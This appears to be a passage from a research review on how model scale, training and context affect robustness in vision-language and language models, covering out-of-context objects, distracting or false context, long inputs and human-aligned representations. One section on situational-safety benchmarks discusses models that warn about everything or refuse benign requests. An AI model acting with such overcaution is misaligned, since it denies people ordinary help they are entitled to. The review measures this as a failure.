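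The other scores show how much those differences can matter. SmolVLM2, with 2.2 billion parameters, scored 70.95, while VILA1.5, with 13 billion, scored 60.41. No models in the results differ only in size. Developers have released much stronger models since.

The team also measured what a little targeted training could do. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 questions built in the same way from other COCO photographs. For each question, the model produced eight answers, and each answer earned a reward for being correct and another for using the required format. The training then made answers more or less likely according to

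advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight) ÷ standard deviation of the eight rewards

Training on misleading scenes raised the model's F1 score from 79.55 to 82.79, mostly by reducing false reports. The model correctly rejected 89.8 percent of absent objects, up from 84.7, but its recall of present objects rose only from 74.6 to 75.9 percent, so the training hardly helped it detect unexpected objects. Its score rose from 87.5 to 90.5 on 200 questions from AMBER, another test of false reports, but barely changed on 200 questions about visual illusions and figures.

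### Replacing the object and keeping the scene

Asking a model to name an object at a marked position is a fairer test of recognition because the model cannot overlook the object. In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) edited photographs from COCO. They erased an object, such as a laptop in an office, and used an image generator to replace it with another of similar real-world size that was closely, moderately or barely related to the scene. As a control, they replaced some objects with a new example of the same kind.

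Six models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters then named the objects. On average, they named about 80 percent correctly in the original photographs and did equally well when a new laptop replaced the old one, so the editing did not cause errors. For other replacements, accuracy was about 50 percent when the object was closely related to the scene and about 40 percent when it was moderately or barely related.

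The 10-point difference between fitting and clashing replacements is better evidence of the scene's effect than the drop from 80 to 50 percent. That drop occurred with replacements that fitted the scene, so a clash cannot explain it. Those replacements may have been less familiar objects, or ones with several possible names.

Tests with added visual noise give stronger evidence. When the object clashed with the scene, covering the surroundings with noise improved accuracy, and heavier noise improved it more. When moderate noise covered the object instead, the models still named about half of the objects from the original photographs, but almost none of the replacements. They were now relying mainly on the scene, which suggested the wrong object when the original had been replaced. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in people. A suitable scene helped when the object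 was hard to see, and an unsuitable scene was worse than no scene at all.

Merlo and colleagues also examined the smallest model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the picture contributes when the model produces a word. The model gave more weight to objects that clashed with the scene, even when it named them wrongly. The same pattern appeared with unedited photographs from another dataset, so the editing does not explain it. The model may have detected that something was out of place without identifying it, although attention weights are only indirect evidence of what a model has detected.

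### Unusual company, and a direct comparison with people

In November 2026, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, examined the effect of neighbouring objects. They measured how typical a pair of objects is by how often the two appear together:

typicality = log[p(a, b) ÷ (p(a) × p(b))] ÷ −log p(a, b)

Here p(a) is the share of photographs that contain object a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both objects. Typicality is 1 if the objects always appear together, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they never appear together. For example, suppose toasters and microwaves each appear in 1 percent of photographs and appear together in 0.5 percent. Their typicality is then log 50 ÷ log 200, or about 0.74. Toasters and giraffes never appear together in the COCO training photographs, so their typicality is −1.

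On real photographs, the tested models scored 5.4 to 11 points lower when an object appeared with atypical neighbours. More training data did not reduce the gap, which was 9.5 points for a CLIP model trained on 400 million captioned images and 11 points for one of the same size trained on about 2 billion. Larger models did somewhat better. Replacing the image network in one object detector with a much larger one cut the gap from 9.5 points to 5.4, though the larger network also has a different design.

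The team also generated simple scenes in which every object was meant to be fully visible, and asked people to list what they could identify. People found the main object in 98.3 percent of scenes where it appeared alone and in 97.3 percent of scenes where it appeared with objects never found near it in COCO. The task was much less hurried than naming an object after a fifth of a second, which may be why unusual surroundings hardly affected people here. DINOv3, which the team had trained to label COCO objects, fell from 98 to 67 percent. Since people could identify the objects, the pictures contained enough information, and the model's errors came from how it processed them. DINOv3 is an image model, not a vision-language model. LLaVA-OneVision, the only model in the study that answers questions in words, showed smaller gaps on the generated scenes, and these did not grow as the number of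 unusual neighbours rose.

Pasting randomly chosen objects into DINOv3's training photographs reduced its gap on generated scenes from 22.2 points to about zero, and its gap on real photographs from 5.5 points to 4.1. Gairola and colleagues propose choosing atypical objects to paste, which reduced the gap on real photographs only slightly further, to 3.9. Most of the gap therefore remained on real photographs, which are the better guide to ordinary use.

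### What one object suggests about a scene

A model can be misled by a scene only if it has learned which objects belong there. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026) measured this knowledge directly in *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*. They hid everything in a photograph except one object and asked two models to choose among eight scenes, such as a bathroom, a forest or a coast.

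| | LLaVA 1.5, 13 billion parameters | InternVL3.5, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Correct scene, whole photograph | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| Correct scene, object only | 58.6% | 53.4% |
| A scene where the object could occur, object only | 85.5% | 84.7% |
| Indoors or outdoors, object only | 93.8% | 85.0% |

Random guessing would identify the correct scene 12.5 percent of the time. Many of the errors were reasonable, because a chair shown alone could come from several rooms and the picture no longer showed which one.

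The models did better with large objects, objects common in a scene, and objects found in few other scenes. In earlier experiments, Sandro Wiesmann and Melissa Võ found that the same properties predict how well people judge scenes from single objects. People also find it easier to tell indoors from outdoors than to name the exact scene. The resemblance is suggestive, but Vilas and colleagues did not test people on the same pictures, so they could not measure how closely the models match human judgement.

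The models sometimes inferred the scene without recognising the object, so their knowledge of scenes does not depend entirely on naming what is in them. LLaVA chose the correct scene 65.6 percent of the time when it identified the object correctly, and 41.8 percent of the time when it did not.

Some knowledge also fails to carry over from language to vision. Given only the object's name, the language model inside InternVL chose a plausible scene about 94 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for InternVL itself working from the picture. A larger language model would not necessarily close this gap, because the existing one already encodes more about where objects belong than InternVL can use when working from a picture.

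### From naming objects to explaining scenes

Explaining why people in a photograph are laughing is much harder than recognising a train in an office. Models have become much better at describing ordinary scenes with people in them. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI*, tested nine models released between 2017 and 2025 on 100 film frames of complicated social situations. In one frame, a nurse gives a boy an injection. People wrote that the boy laughs and yelps with pain while the nurse chuckles. The 2017 model's description was "A young boy wearing a baseball hat and a man." A 2024 GPT-4 model's description included the injection and a patient who seemed to be "reacting energetically to the shot".

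For each frame, 20 people wrote descriptions and others voted for the best one. The researchers measured how close the remaining descriptions were in meaning to the winner. The four older models did worse than the lowest-ranked people. The five newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, did about as well as the highest-ranked people. The newer models also came close to people on 100 pictures that nobody had posted online, so they were not just repeating descriptions from their training data.

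This is good evidence that current models can describe what is happening in a scene, rather than only list the objects in it. It is less certain that they match people in detail, because the score compares numerical encodings of two sentences. The researchers checked this score against human ratings only for descriptions by three of the older models, whose errors were much cruder. A description that gets the injection right but misses the shared laughter might still score well. The encodings also came from GPT and Gemini models, which could favour descriptions written by models from the same families. The progress cannot be credited to size alone, because model designs, training data and training methods also changed over the decade.

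WHOOPS!, introduced in *Breaking Common Sense* (2023), tests understanding of pictures that violate common sense. People made the pictures with image generators, and they violate common sense in 26 ways. *Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Multimodal Models* (2023) describes the set as 500 images with 10,874 annotations. One task is to explain what is wrong with a picture. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) gives the example of a candle burning inside a sealed jar. A model has to recognise the candle, the flame and the seal, and infer that the flame would soon run out of oxygen.

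A model may therefore give a wrong explanation because it missed the seal, or because it detected the seal but failed to connect it with oxygen. Giving the model an accurate written description of the picture would help distinguish these causes, since a model that then succeeds probably had trouble with the image. In 2023, models such as GPT-3 and BLIP-2 did much worse than people on the test, but they are far weaker than current models. The pictures have also been public since then, so a newer model may have seen them in training, as with the photograph of Obama.

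### When the picture changes what a model should do

Sometimes a model must use a scene to decide whether to help. *Multimodal Situational Safety* (2024) contains 1,960 request-picture pairs, half safe and half unsafe. In an invented example, a question about how to light a charcoal grill is harmless with a picture of a garden but dangerous with a picture of a closed garage, where the fumes can kill. With the garage picture, the model should warn the user instead of just giving instructions.

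The models tested in 2024 struggled to take the setting into account when judging safety. The study distinguishes failures to understand the picture from failures to reason about safety, which need different remedies. A model that does not recognise that the picture shows a garage needs better vision, while one that recognises the garage and still gives instructions that are unsafe there has failed to use the situation. The result does not establish what current models can do or whether larger models do better.

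A model could also pass the unsafe half by warning about everything. Including safe pictures reveals this because unnecessary warnings then count against the model. *Can't See the Forest for the Trees* (2025) similarly includes a separate set of examples to test whether a model is too cautious. In its unsafe examples, the picture and the text are each harmless alone but harmful together, so a filter that checks them separately would miss every one. A filter strict enough to block them all might also refuse the person lighting a grill in the garden.

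## Whether larger language models weigh context by its relevance

A researcher can add a sentence before a question and measure how much it changes a language model's answer. Models rarely misread a short sentence, so this mostly tests how much weight they give it. Supporters of scale expect larger models to be better at judging how much weight the sentence deserves, while critics do not.

### Contextual entrainment

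Contextual entrainment is a language model's tendency to favour a token merely because it appeared earlier in the text. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) named the effect and found it even for random words, although the meaning of the earlier text influenced its strength. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured how it changes with model size. They used short factual prompts, such as "The capital of Germany is", and put one of four kinds of text before each:

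| Kind of text | Example | Token that might be copied |
|---|---|---|
| False | The capital of Germany is Munich. | Munich |
| Related | The capital of France is Paris. | Paris |
| Irrelevant | Dolphins are mammals. | mammals |
| Random word | Telescope. | Telescope |

Before a model picks the next token, it gives every possible token a score, known as a logit. The entrainment of a token is

E = the token's score with the added text − its score without the added text

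Raising a token's score by 1 multiplies its odds against any token whose score stays the same by about 2.7. In the smallest model tested, the false statement raised the wrong answer's score by 9.69 on average, which multiplies those odds by about 16,000.

The team tested seven Cerebras-GPT models with between 111 million and 13 billion parameters, and fitted a power law to each kind of text:

E(N) = aN^b

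N is the number of parameters, and a and b are fitted constants. Entrainment weakens as models grow if b is negative and strengthens if b is positive. The largest model has 117 times as many parameters as the smallest, so under the formula entrainment changes by a factor of 117^b. For false statements, b is −0.33 and the factor is about 0.21, which would reduce 9.69 to about 2.0.

| Kind of text | b | Measured at 111 million | Predicted at 13 billion | Measured at 13 billion |
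|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | −0.330 | 9.69 | 2.0 | 2.30 |
| Related | −0.135 | 7.06 | 3.7 | 3.90 |
| Irrelevant | +0.091 | 3.02 | 4.7 | 4.61 |
| Random word | +0.217 | 0.82 | 2.3 | 1.97 |

The formula's predictions are close, but they don't capture the levelling-off between 2.7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Over that range, entrainment by false statements went from 2.46 to 2.77 to 2.30, and entrainment by irrelevant statements barely changed. Extending the curves to models with hundreds of billions of parameters would therefore be a guess.

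Larger Cerebras-GPT models were also trained on more text, so these results do not isolate the effect of parameter count. The Pythia models isolate its effect better because they were all trained on the same amount of text. Their exponents have the same signs as Cerebras-GPT's (−0.26, −0.09, +0.08 and +0.16), and their trends for false statements and random words continued up to 12 billion parameters.

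Kukreja and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at ignoring false claims and worse at ignoring irrelevant words. The second conclusion needs qualifying, because an irrelevant word causes a mistake only if it scores higher than the right answer. After a random word, the right answer outscored that word by an average of 5.54 in the smallest Cerebras-GPT model and 8.24 in the largest. The largest model copied more, but it was also much better at recalling the right answers. However, its margin was no bigger than that of the 1.3-billion-parameter model, so above that size the extra copying cancelled the gains in factual recall. After a false statement, the wrong answer led by 5.53 in the smallest model, while the right answer led by 1.03 in the largest.

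Some copying is also sensible, because a text that mentions a telescope is more likely than most to mention one again, and a model trained to predict text should learn this. Copying is a mistake only where a telescope could not be the answer.

### When memory is out of date

A model should resist a statement that contradicts its memory only when the memory is right. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of the men's football World Cup. Argentina were champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model trained before that final needs to accept the new result when a user supplies it.

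The odds formula shows why the two cases differ. Suppose a sentence is 50 times as likely to appear in a prompt if it is true as if it is false (the numbers are invented). If the model's memory favours Berlin over Munich as Germany's capital by 10,000 to 1, a sentence naming Munich leaves Berlin ahead by 200 to 1. But World Cup champions change often, so the odds against Spain having won the latest tournament might be only 5 to 1. A sentence saying Spain won would then make it the favourite by 10 to 1. A model that weighs context well should reject the sentence about Munich and accept the one about Spain.

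Kukreja and colleagues tested only false statements that contradicted what the models had learned. Larger models accepted these statements less often, which could mean that they are better at judging whether a statement is true, or just that they rely more on what they learned in training. In the second case, larger models would also be more likely to reject context that correctly updates what they learned.

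Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters. One prompt stated that the capital of Poland is London, then asked for the capital of Poland. Larger models gave the memorised answer more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and reliance on memory.

Part of this correlation arises because small models have learned fewer of the facts. The correlation was 0.81 for questions about who wrote a book, but the GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models answered none of these correctly, even without a false statement in the prompt. Capitals and official languages make a fairer test, since every model with at least 1.4 billion parameters got at least 85 percent of them right. The correlations were weaker there, at 0.48 for capitals and 0.43 for official languages.

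Details that should make no difference often mattered more than size:

- Replacing the question with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" and similar openings changed how often one model relied on memory by 95 percentage points.
- In the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, a passage about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised acceptance of the falsehood from 29 to 93 percent.
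- In some Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models, the same kind of passage lowered acceptance, by as much as 28 and 39 points.

A model that weighed statements by their relevance and reliability would give nearly the same answer each time. These swings suggest that many models have no consistent way of choosing between memory and context.

How much a model should rely on the supplied text or on its stored knowledge depends on the task. *Task Matters* (2025) found that conflicts between the two did little harm on tasks that needed hardly any stored knowledge, but a lot of harm on tasks that needed much of it. Repeating the supplied text made models rely on it more, which could help on tasks that need little stored knowledge but could make answers worse when the stored knowledge is right.

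### Relabelled examples

An earlier experiment seems to contradict the finding that larger models rely more on memory. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models tasks such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. The prompt contained 16 examples of each type with the labels swapped, so that every positive sentence was labelled "negative". The team marked the answers by the ordinary labels, so a model that follows the examples perfectly scores 0 percent, and one that ignores them scores as well as usual.

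Small models mostly kept using the ordinary labels. The score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 percent to 22.5 percent, so it usually followed the examples instead. Google's PaLM models, which differ only in size, showed the same pattern, and the larger ones scored as low as 31 percent. But size alone was not enough to make a model follow the examples, since GPT-3 never scored below chance, even with 175 billion parameters.

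In a related test, the team replaced the labels with meaningless ones such as "foo" and "bar". Larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones and gained more from extra examples, which indicates that they were better at working out a rule from the prompt.

A model can follow many consistent examples with swapped labels and still resist a single false statement, partly because the amount of evidence differs. Suppose a model's memory favours the usual meaning of a label by 1,000 to 1, and each swapped example halves those odds. One example leaves them at 500 to 1, ten bring them to about even, and 32 make the swapped meaning far more likely.

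Copying also cannot explain Wei and colleagues' results. Each label appeared 16 times in the prompt, so entrainment would favour both about equally. The model has to use the pairing of labels with sentences. A small model may copy "Munich" because the word has just appeared, yet be unable to learn a new rule from 32 examples.

Following the examples is also more reasonable than accepting the claim about Munich, because a user can decide what a label means for a task but not which city is a capital. Larger models may be sensitive to this difference, though neither study ran both tests on the same models. The entrainment study may also not have included a model large enough to follow swapped labels. The largest GPT-3 model has 13 times as many parameters as the largest Cerebras-GPT model, but Wei and colleagues still class it as "small" because it did not reverse its answers.

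Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, offer a mathematical explanation for the greater sensitivity of large models. They analysed very simple transformers that learn to predict a number from several features. A small model has room for only the most important features. A larger one also uses the minor ones, so it takes in more noise if noise affects all the features. The proof concerns models with one or two layers and measures size by the number of features a model can use or the number of attention components it has. It therefore shows only that such a trade-off is possible in large language models.

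### Irrelevant details that look relevant

Irrelevant text hurts a model's performance most when it resembles something useful. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) recounts that in GSM-IC, an early test, adding irrelevant facts to school maths problems substantially lowered accuracy. For example, suppose Mia bakes 24 rolls and sells 15, and four of the rolls are darker than the rest. She has nine left, but a model might also subtract the four dark rolls.

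*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) compared the effects of adding different kinds of text to word problems. When the models worked step by step, filler containing numbers lowered accuracy by 5.2 points, and clauses written to fit the story lowered it by about twice as much. Filler without numbers had no measurable effect. The models seem to use details that resemble the facts they need, since simply copying earlier words would not produce this ranking.

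Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, ran a broader test on seven models from 2025, all trained to reason before answering. They took 11 existing tests, including maths, science questions, document searches and customer-service tasks. They added to each question a random document, an unrelated chat, or a misleading passage that resembled the question but did not help to answer it.

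The paper's most quoted result is an 80 percent fall in one model's average score. That average is a harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to the lowest scores, so it fell sharply when the model's score on one customer-service test dropped from 10.2 to 0.8. The model's ordinary average fell by about 45 percent. The table gives ordinary averages for two pairs of related models.

| Model | Nothing added | Random document | Unrelated chat | Misleading passage |
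|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 62.7 | 49.0 | 51.4 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 63.5 | 54.4 | 53.8 | 40.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3 | 67.3 | 60.8 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2 | 74.2 | 67.3 | 57.0 |

The larger Qwen3 model handled random documents better than the smaller one, but both lost about 36 percent of their score when given misleading passages. The comparison is imperfect because the larger model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. Google has not published the sizes of the Gemini models. Pro, the more capable of the two, scored higher than Flash throughout but lost a slightly larger share of its score when given misleading passages (29 percent, compared with 26 percent for Flash).

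The entrainment study found that larger models were more susceptible to irrelevant words, but it measured entrainment, which is a change in one word's score. For the random-document result, Lee and colleagues counted correct answers, which also depend on how well the model can do the task. The apparent conflict between the two results may come from this difference in measurement.

Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to handle distractions by adding useless material to its training questions. With misleading passages, its harmonic mean rose from 24.6 to 31.5 when the training rewarded only correct answers, and to 33.4 when it also rewarded picking out the useful information. Training the model to imitate good answers instead lowered the score to 16.7. The gain from rewards fits the data-first view, since the number of parameters did not change, but the training method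 clearly mattered too.

### What instruction training changes

Developers usually train a language model further on examples of instructions and good responses before releasing it as an assistant. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters before and after this instruction training. The training made the models less likely to accept short falsehoods in their prompts, one of which was that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball.

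| Model | One false sentence: before | One false sentence: after | Detailed false passage: before | Detailed false passage: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

(The figures show how often the model followed the falsehood.)

The models were the same size before and after instruction training, so the training accounts for their greater resistance to a single sentence. That resistance nearly vanished when the claim came with a few invented details, such as Messi being drafted into the NBA, even though such details are easy to make up and add little independent evidence. The models seem to have learned to resist claims stated without detail more than to check claims against facts they had already learned.

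Pandere and colleagues also found that much the same attention heads (the components that carry information from one part of the text to another) settled the conflict before and after instruction training. In models without that training, suppressing just five of these heads cut the rate of following the false sentence by 31 to 83 points. Instruction training had mostly changed how strongly these heads acted, without building a new mechanism for judging sources.

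In Fouilhé and colleagues' tests, further training increased Ministral-3 Instruct models' reliance on memory by an average of 21 points but reduced Qwen3 models' reliance by 13. Instruction-trained PaLM models were worse than the originals at following swapped labels but better at learning meaningless ones. The mix of training examples may explain some of these differences. Many instruction examples can be answered without using the text that the user supplies, which may teach a model to neglect it (*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, 2024).

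A much more capable model has also been vulnerable to plausible falsehoods. In an experiment described in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 correctly answered 89.2 percent of questions that depend on stored knowledge, but only 33.7 percent when the prompt contained a highly plausible contradiction. The paper also examines why earlier studies disagree. Models kept to their memory 47 percent of the time in a study that only swapped a name in a passage, but followed the context 96 percent of the time in one that used fluent counter-evidence. The paper attributes this difference to the quality of the contradicting evidence, and other disagreements to the number of sources, the amount of evidence and the type of task.

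### What step-by-step reasoning changes

Reasoning before answering improves models' accuracy more consistently than size or instruction training improves their use of context. But it mostly raises scores whether or not the text is distracting, unfamiliar or very long, and the accuracy lost on such text is often as large as before.

Training a model to reason helps it handle distractions more than prompting it to work step by step. *DAGGER* (2026) added distracting details to maths problems in Bangla. Models only prompted to show their steps lost up to 40.7 points, while models trained to reason lost 14 to 20 points and used about five times as many tokens. Lee and colleagues found that when distractions were present, longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy. Harder questions also lead to longer reasoning, so the extra reasoning may not have caused the errors.

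Unfamiliar facts are a subtler test, because nothing in the input is irrelevant or contradictory. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaced the names, dates and numbers in the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles with invented ones. Answering questions about each text still required the same reasoning, so a model that worked only from the text should have been just as accurate after the changes.

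All nine models did worse on the invented versions when the answer depended on the replaced details. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate, fell from 95.7 to 92.3 percent over all questions, so its error rate rose by nearly 80 percent. Size made little difference to the gap, which was 3.1 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 3.4 for gpt-oss-120b, although the larger model was about three points more accurate on both versions. The models rarely gave the real-world answer by mistake, so familiar names seem to help them follow a text in some less direct way.

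Training a model to reason raised accuracy by 15.0 points on the real texts and 12.6 on the invented ones, so the gap widened slightly. Tighidet and colleagues also varied gpt-oss-20b's reasoning effort. Accuracy on both versions rose from low to medium effort and fell again at high effort, while the gap stayed between 3 and 4.4 points.

Long inputs present a further problem, since the decisive sentence may be surrounded by hundreds of pages. Earlier work found that models often overlook information in the middle of a long text. *General Decision Models* (2026) still found this pattern in DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, at lengths of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, tested 26 models on inputs of up to a million tokens. Three of them ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning:

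| Model | Reasoning | Score up to 128,000 tokens | Score up to 1 million tokens | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | On | 71.0 | 54.4 | 23% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Off | 63.1 | 50.6 | 20% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | On | 64.3 | 47.1 | 27% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Off | 60.1 | 40.6 | 32% |
| GLM-5 | On | 64.3 | 44.3 | 31% |
| GLM-5 | Off | 49.5 | 37.3 | 25% |

Reasoning raised every score, but with it two of the three models lost a larger share of their score as length increased. Each model has the same number of parameters in both rows, so size cannot explain the improvement.

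Claude Opus 4.6 lost the least, 8.5 percent, and GLM-4.7 without reasoning lost the most, 60.5 percent. Losses were largest in finding particular passages and answering questions from documents, and much smaller in understanding code. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, among others, on inputs of about 128,000 tokens. Several did well on the easier tasks, but performance fell sharply on harder tasks of the same length. Developers have since released stronger models.

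Some of the loss in the longest tests comes from shortened inputs rather than poor use of context. Huang and colleagues cut out the middle of any input that was too long for a model, so if the decisive passage was there, the model never received it.

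## How robust learned representations are

The experiments on images and language show how a model's answers change when its input changes, but seldom reveal the cause, because two models can reach the same answer using very different encodings. Researchers therefore also study learned representations directly.

### How researchers examine a representation

One way to study a model's encodings is to train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on them while leaving the model unchanged. The probe multiplies each number in an encoding by a learned weight and uses the sum to predict a property, such as whether a photograph shows an indoor scene. If it does much better than chance on new photographs, the encodings contain information about that property in a form that is easy to extract, though the model may not use it.

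Another method compares a model's similarity judgements with people's. In the odd-one-out task, people look at three pictures and choose the one that is least like the other two. To get a model's answer, researchers calculate the similarity of each pair of encodings x and y:

similarity = (x · y) ÷ (length of x × length of y)

*Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) compares how people and image models pick the odd one out of three pictures. The model's choice is the picture left over after the most similar pair is grouped together, and guessing would match a person's choice a third of the time. In one example with a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people choose the starfish, but most image models choose the cat because they give more weight to superficial features such as background colour and texture.

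Neither method shows what causes a model's answers. To find out, researchers set a component's output to zero while the model runs, or replace it with the component's output for a different input, and measure how the answer changes. This evidence also needs careful interpretation, because disabling a component that many others depend on can impair the model's performance generally.

### Size, training data and human similarity judgements

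*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared many image models with 1.46 million odd-one-out choices that more than 5,000 people made about pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. People often disagree (a knife, a table and a candelabra have no obvious odd one out), so even a perfect model could match only about 67 percent of the choices.

Larger ImageNet-trained networks classified images more accurately but did not consistently agree more with people. Across all models, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and agreement with people was only 0.099. For networks of the same design, agreement depended heavily on the training objective, the quantity that training optimizes. Changing the design but not the objective made little difference. Models trained on captioned images, or on larger and more varied collections than ImageNet, agreed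 with people substantially more.

This is evidence that the number of parameters is not the main cause, but dataset size may still matter, because the better datasets were both larger and more varied. The team also found that part of the problem was how the models weighted what they had learned. Fitting a linear transformation of the encodings to some of the human choices raised agreement on new pictures and on two other sets of human judgements. Agreement was good for food and animals but weak for sports equipment and royal objects. One possible reason is that many animals look alike, whereas a crown and a throne are linked by custom.

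In a later Nature paper, *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) used human judgements to reorganise the encodings. They first fitted a small adapter to one image model so that it imitated people's choices. They then used this "teacher" to judge a huge number of new triplets of ImageNet photographs, and trained other models to imitate its judgements. They needed the teacher's judgements because the human choices covered too few pictures to retrain a large model directly without making it lose earlier skills.

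The team tested the models on three kinds of new human judgements: between broad categories, within one category, and across a category boundary.

| Type of judgement | Models before | Models after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Within one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Category boundary | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

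(A model can score higher than the agreement among people because the test compares it with the majority's choice, from which individuals often depart.)

Two of Google's general-purpose models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better image models had before retraining, or slightly better. Although the Gemini models had learned from language as well as images, they did clearly worse than the retrained image models.

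Retraining also made the models more robust. They became better at learning new categories from a single example in 32 of 40 tests. Accuracy rose on all four tests of distribution shift, in which a model learns a category from some of its subtypes and must recognise others. It also rose, by up to 9.5 points, on a set of photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them. The retraining didn't change the models' size, so the gains came from what they learned. The gains might be smaller on very different pictures, because the retraining and the distribution-shift tests both used ImageNet photographs.

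### When the odd one out depends on context

These comparisons assume that each set of three pictures has one correct odd one out, regardless of context. But in a set showing a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, the cart could go with the canoe, because both are vehicles, or with the dog, because both pictures contain an animal. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* to show how a fourth picture can resolve the ambiguity. When that picture shows a deer, people treat the canoe as the odd one out.

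To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses invented encodings with only two features, "animal" and "vehicle". The dog is (1, 0), the canoe is (0, 1) and the cart is (0.6, 0.8). All three have length 1, so the similarity of a pair is the sum of the products of their corresponding features. Suppose the deer doubles the weight of "animal" and halves the weight of "vehicle".

| | No context | Deer as context |
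|---|---|---|
| Dog and cart | 0.6 | 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 |
| Canoe and cart | 0.8 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |
| Dog and canoe | 0 | 0 |
| Odd one out | dog | canoe |

The three encodings are the same in both columns, and only the weights used to compare them differ. A model that always compares encodings the same way will choose the dog every time. If half the trials showed a deer and half a lorry, and people chose the canoe when shown the deer and the dog when shown the lorry, that model would agree with them on half the trials, however many parameters it had.

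Born and colleagues trained a small network that turns the encoding of the context picture into weights for comparing the other three. They added it to three image models and to versions of those models retrained to agree with people. In all six cases, it predicted people's choices better than a version that ignored the context picture, by up to 15 percent.

The researchers built this task from a different one, in which participants picked, from eight pictures, the two most like a central context picture. They then combined each chosen pair with a picture the participant had passed over, which became the odd one out. A system without the context picture lacked the information that determined the answer, so the 15 percent mostly measures how much that information helps. The researchers left the underlying image models unchanged, so the result also shows that the models' encodings already contained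 features useful for the task.

### What a match with brain recordings shows

In language, the number of parameters appears to matter more. Hong, Wang and colleagues recorded brain activity in epilepsy patients listening to a half-hour podcast (*Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, eLife, 2026). For each of 160 electrodes, they fitted a linear regression that predicted the signal shortly before and after each word from a language model's encoding of the word. They scored each language model by the correlation between the predicted and recorded signals on a stretch of the podcast that they had not used for fitting.

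Across models with 82 million to 70 billion parameters, scores rose with size until about 7 billion parameters and then levelled off. In the fairest comparison, between four models with 125 million to 20 billion parameters trained on the same text, the larger models did significantly better than the smallest at about a third of the electrodes.

A match like this shows that a model's encodings contain information about whatever drives the brain signal, but not that the model and the brain work in the same way. A football score would help predict a fan's heart rate, even though a scoreboard works nothing like a heart. The regression can also give any weight to any feature, whereas the basic odd-one-out test uses the encodings as they are. Larger models might therefore contain more of the information people use without organising it as people do, in which case the results for images and language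 would not conflict.

Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, tested whether models and brains process language in the same order. Using brain recordings from three people who each listened to ten hours of audiobooks, they checked whether a model's early layers best matched early brain activity and its later layers best matched later activity. The correlation between a layer's depth and the time of its best match was 0.44 in a Pythia model with 14 million parameters and 0.96 in one with 12 billion, trained on the same data. Context mattered at least as much as size. In one 3-billion-parameter model, the correlation rose from 0.19 with no preceding text to 0.93 with 1,000 words of it, though the gains slowed considerably after the first 50 words.

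Researchers disagree about how far the effect of size extends. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) found that models with 3 billion parameters matched brain activity as well as models with 7 to 14 billion. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) found no systematic gain between about 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. Larger models also have longer encodings, which give the regression more variables for predicting brain activity. A review, *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), describes an experiment in which correcting for this shrank or reversed the benefit of size. Hong and colleagues reduced all their encodings to the same length and still found a benefit from size, although every model's score fell.

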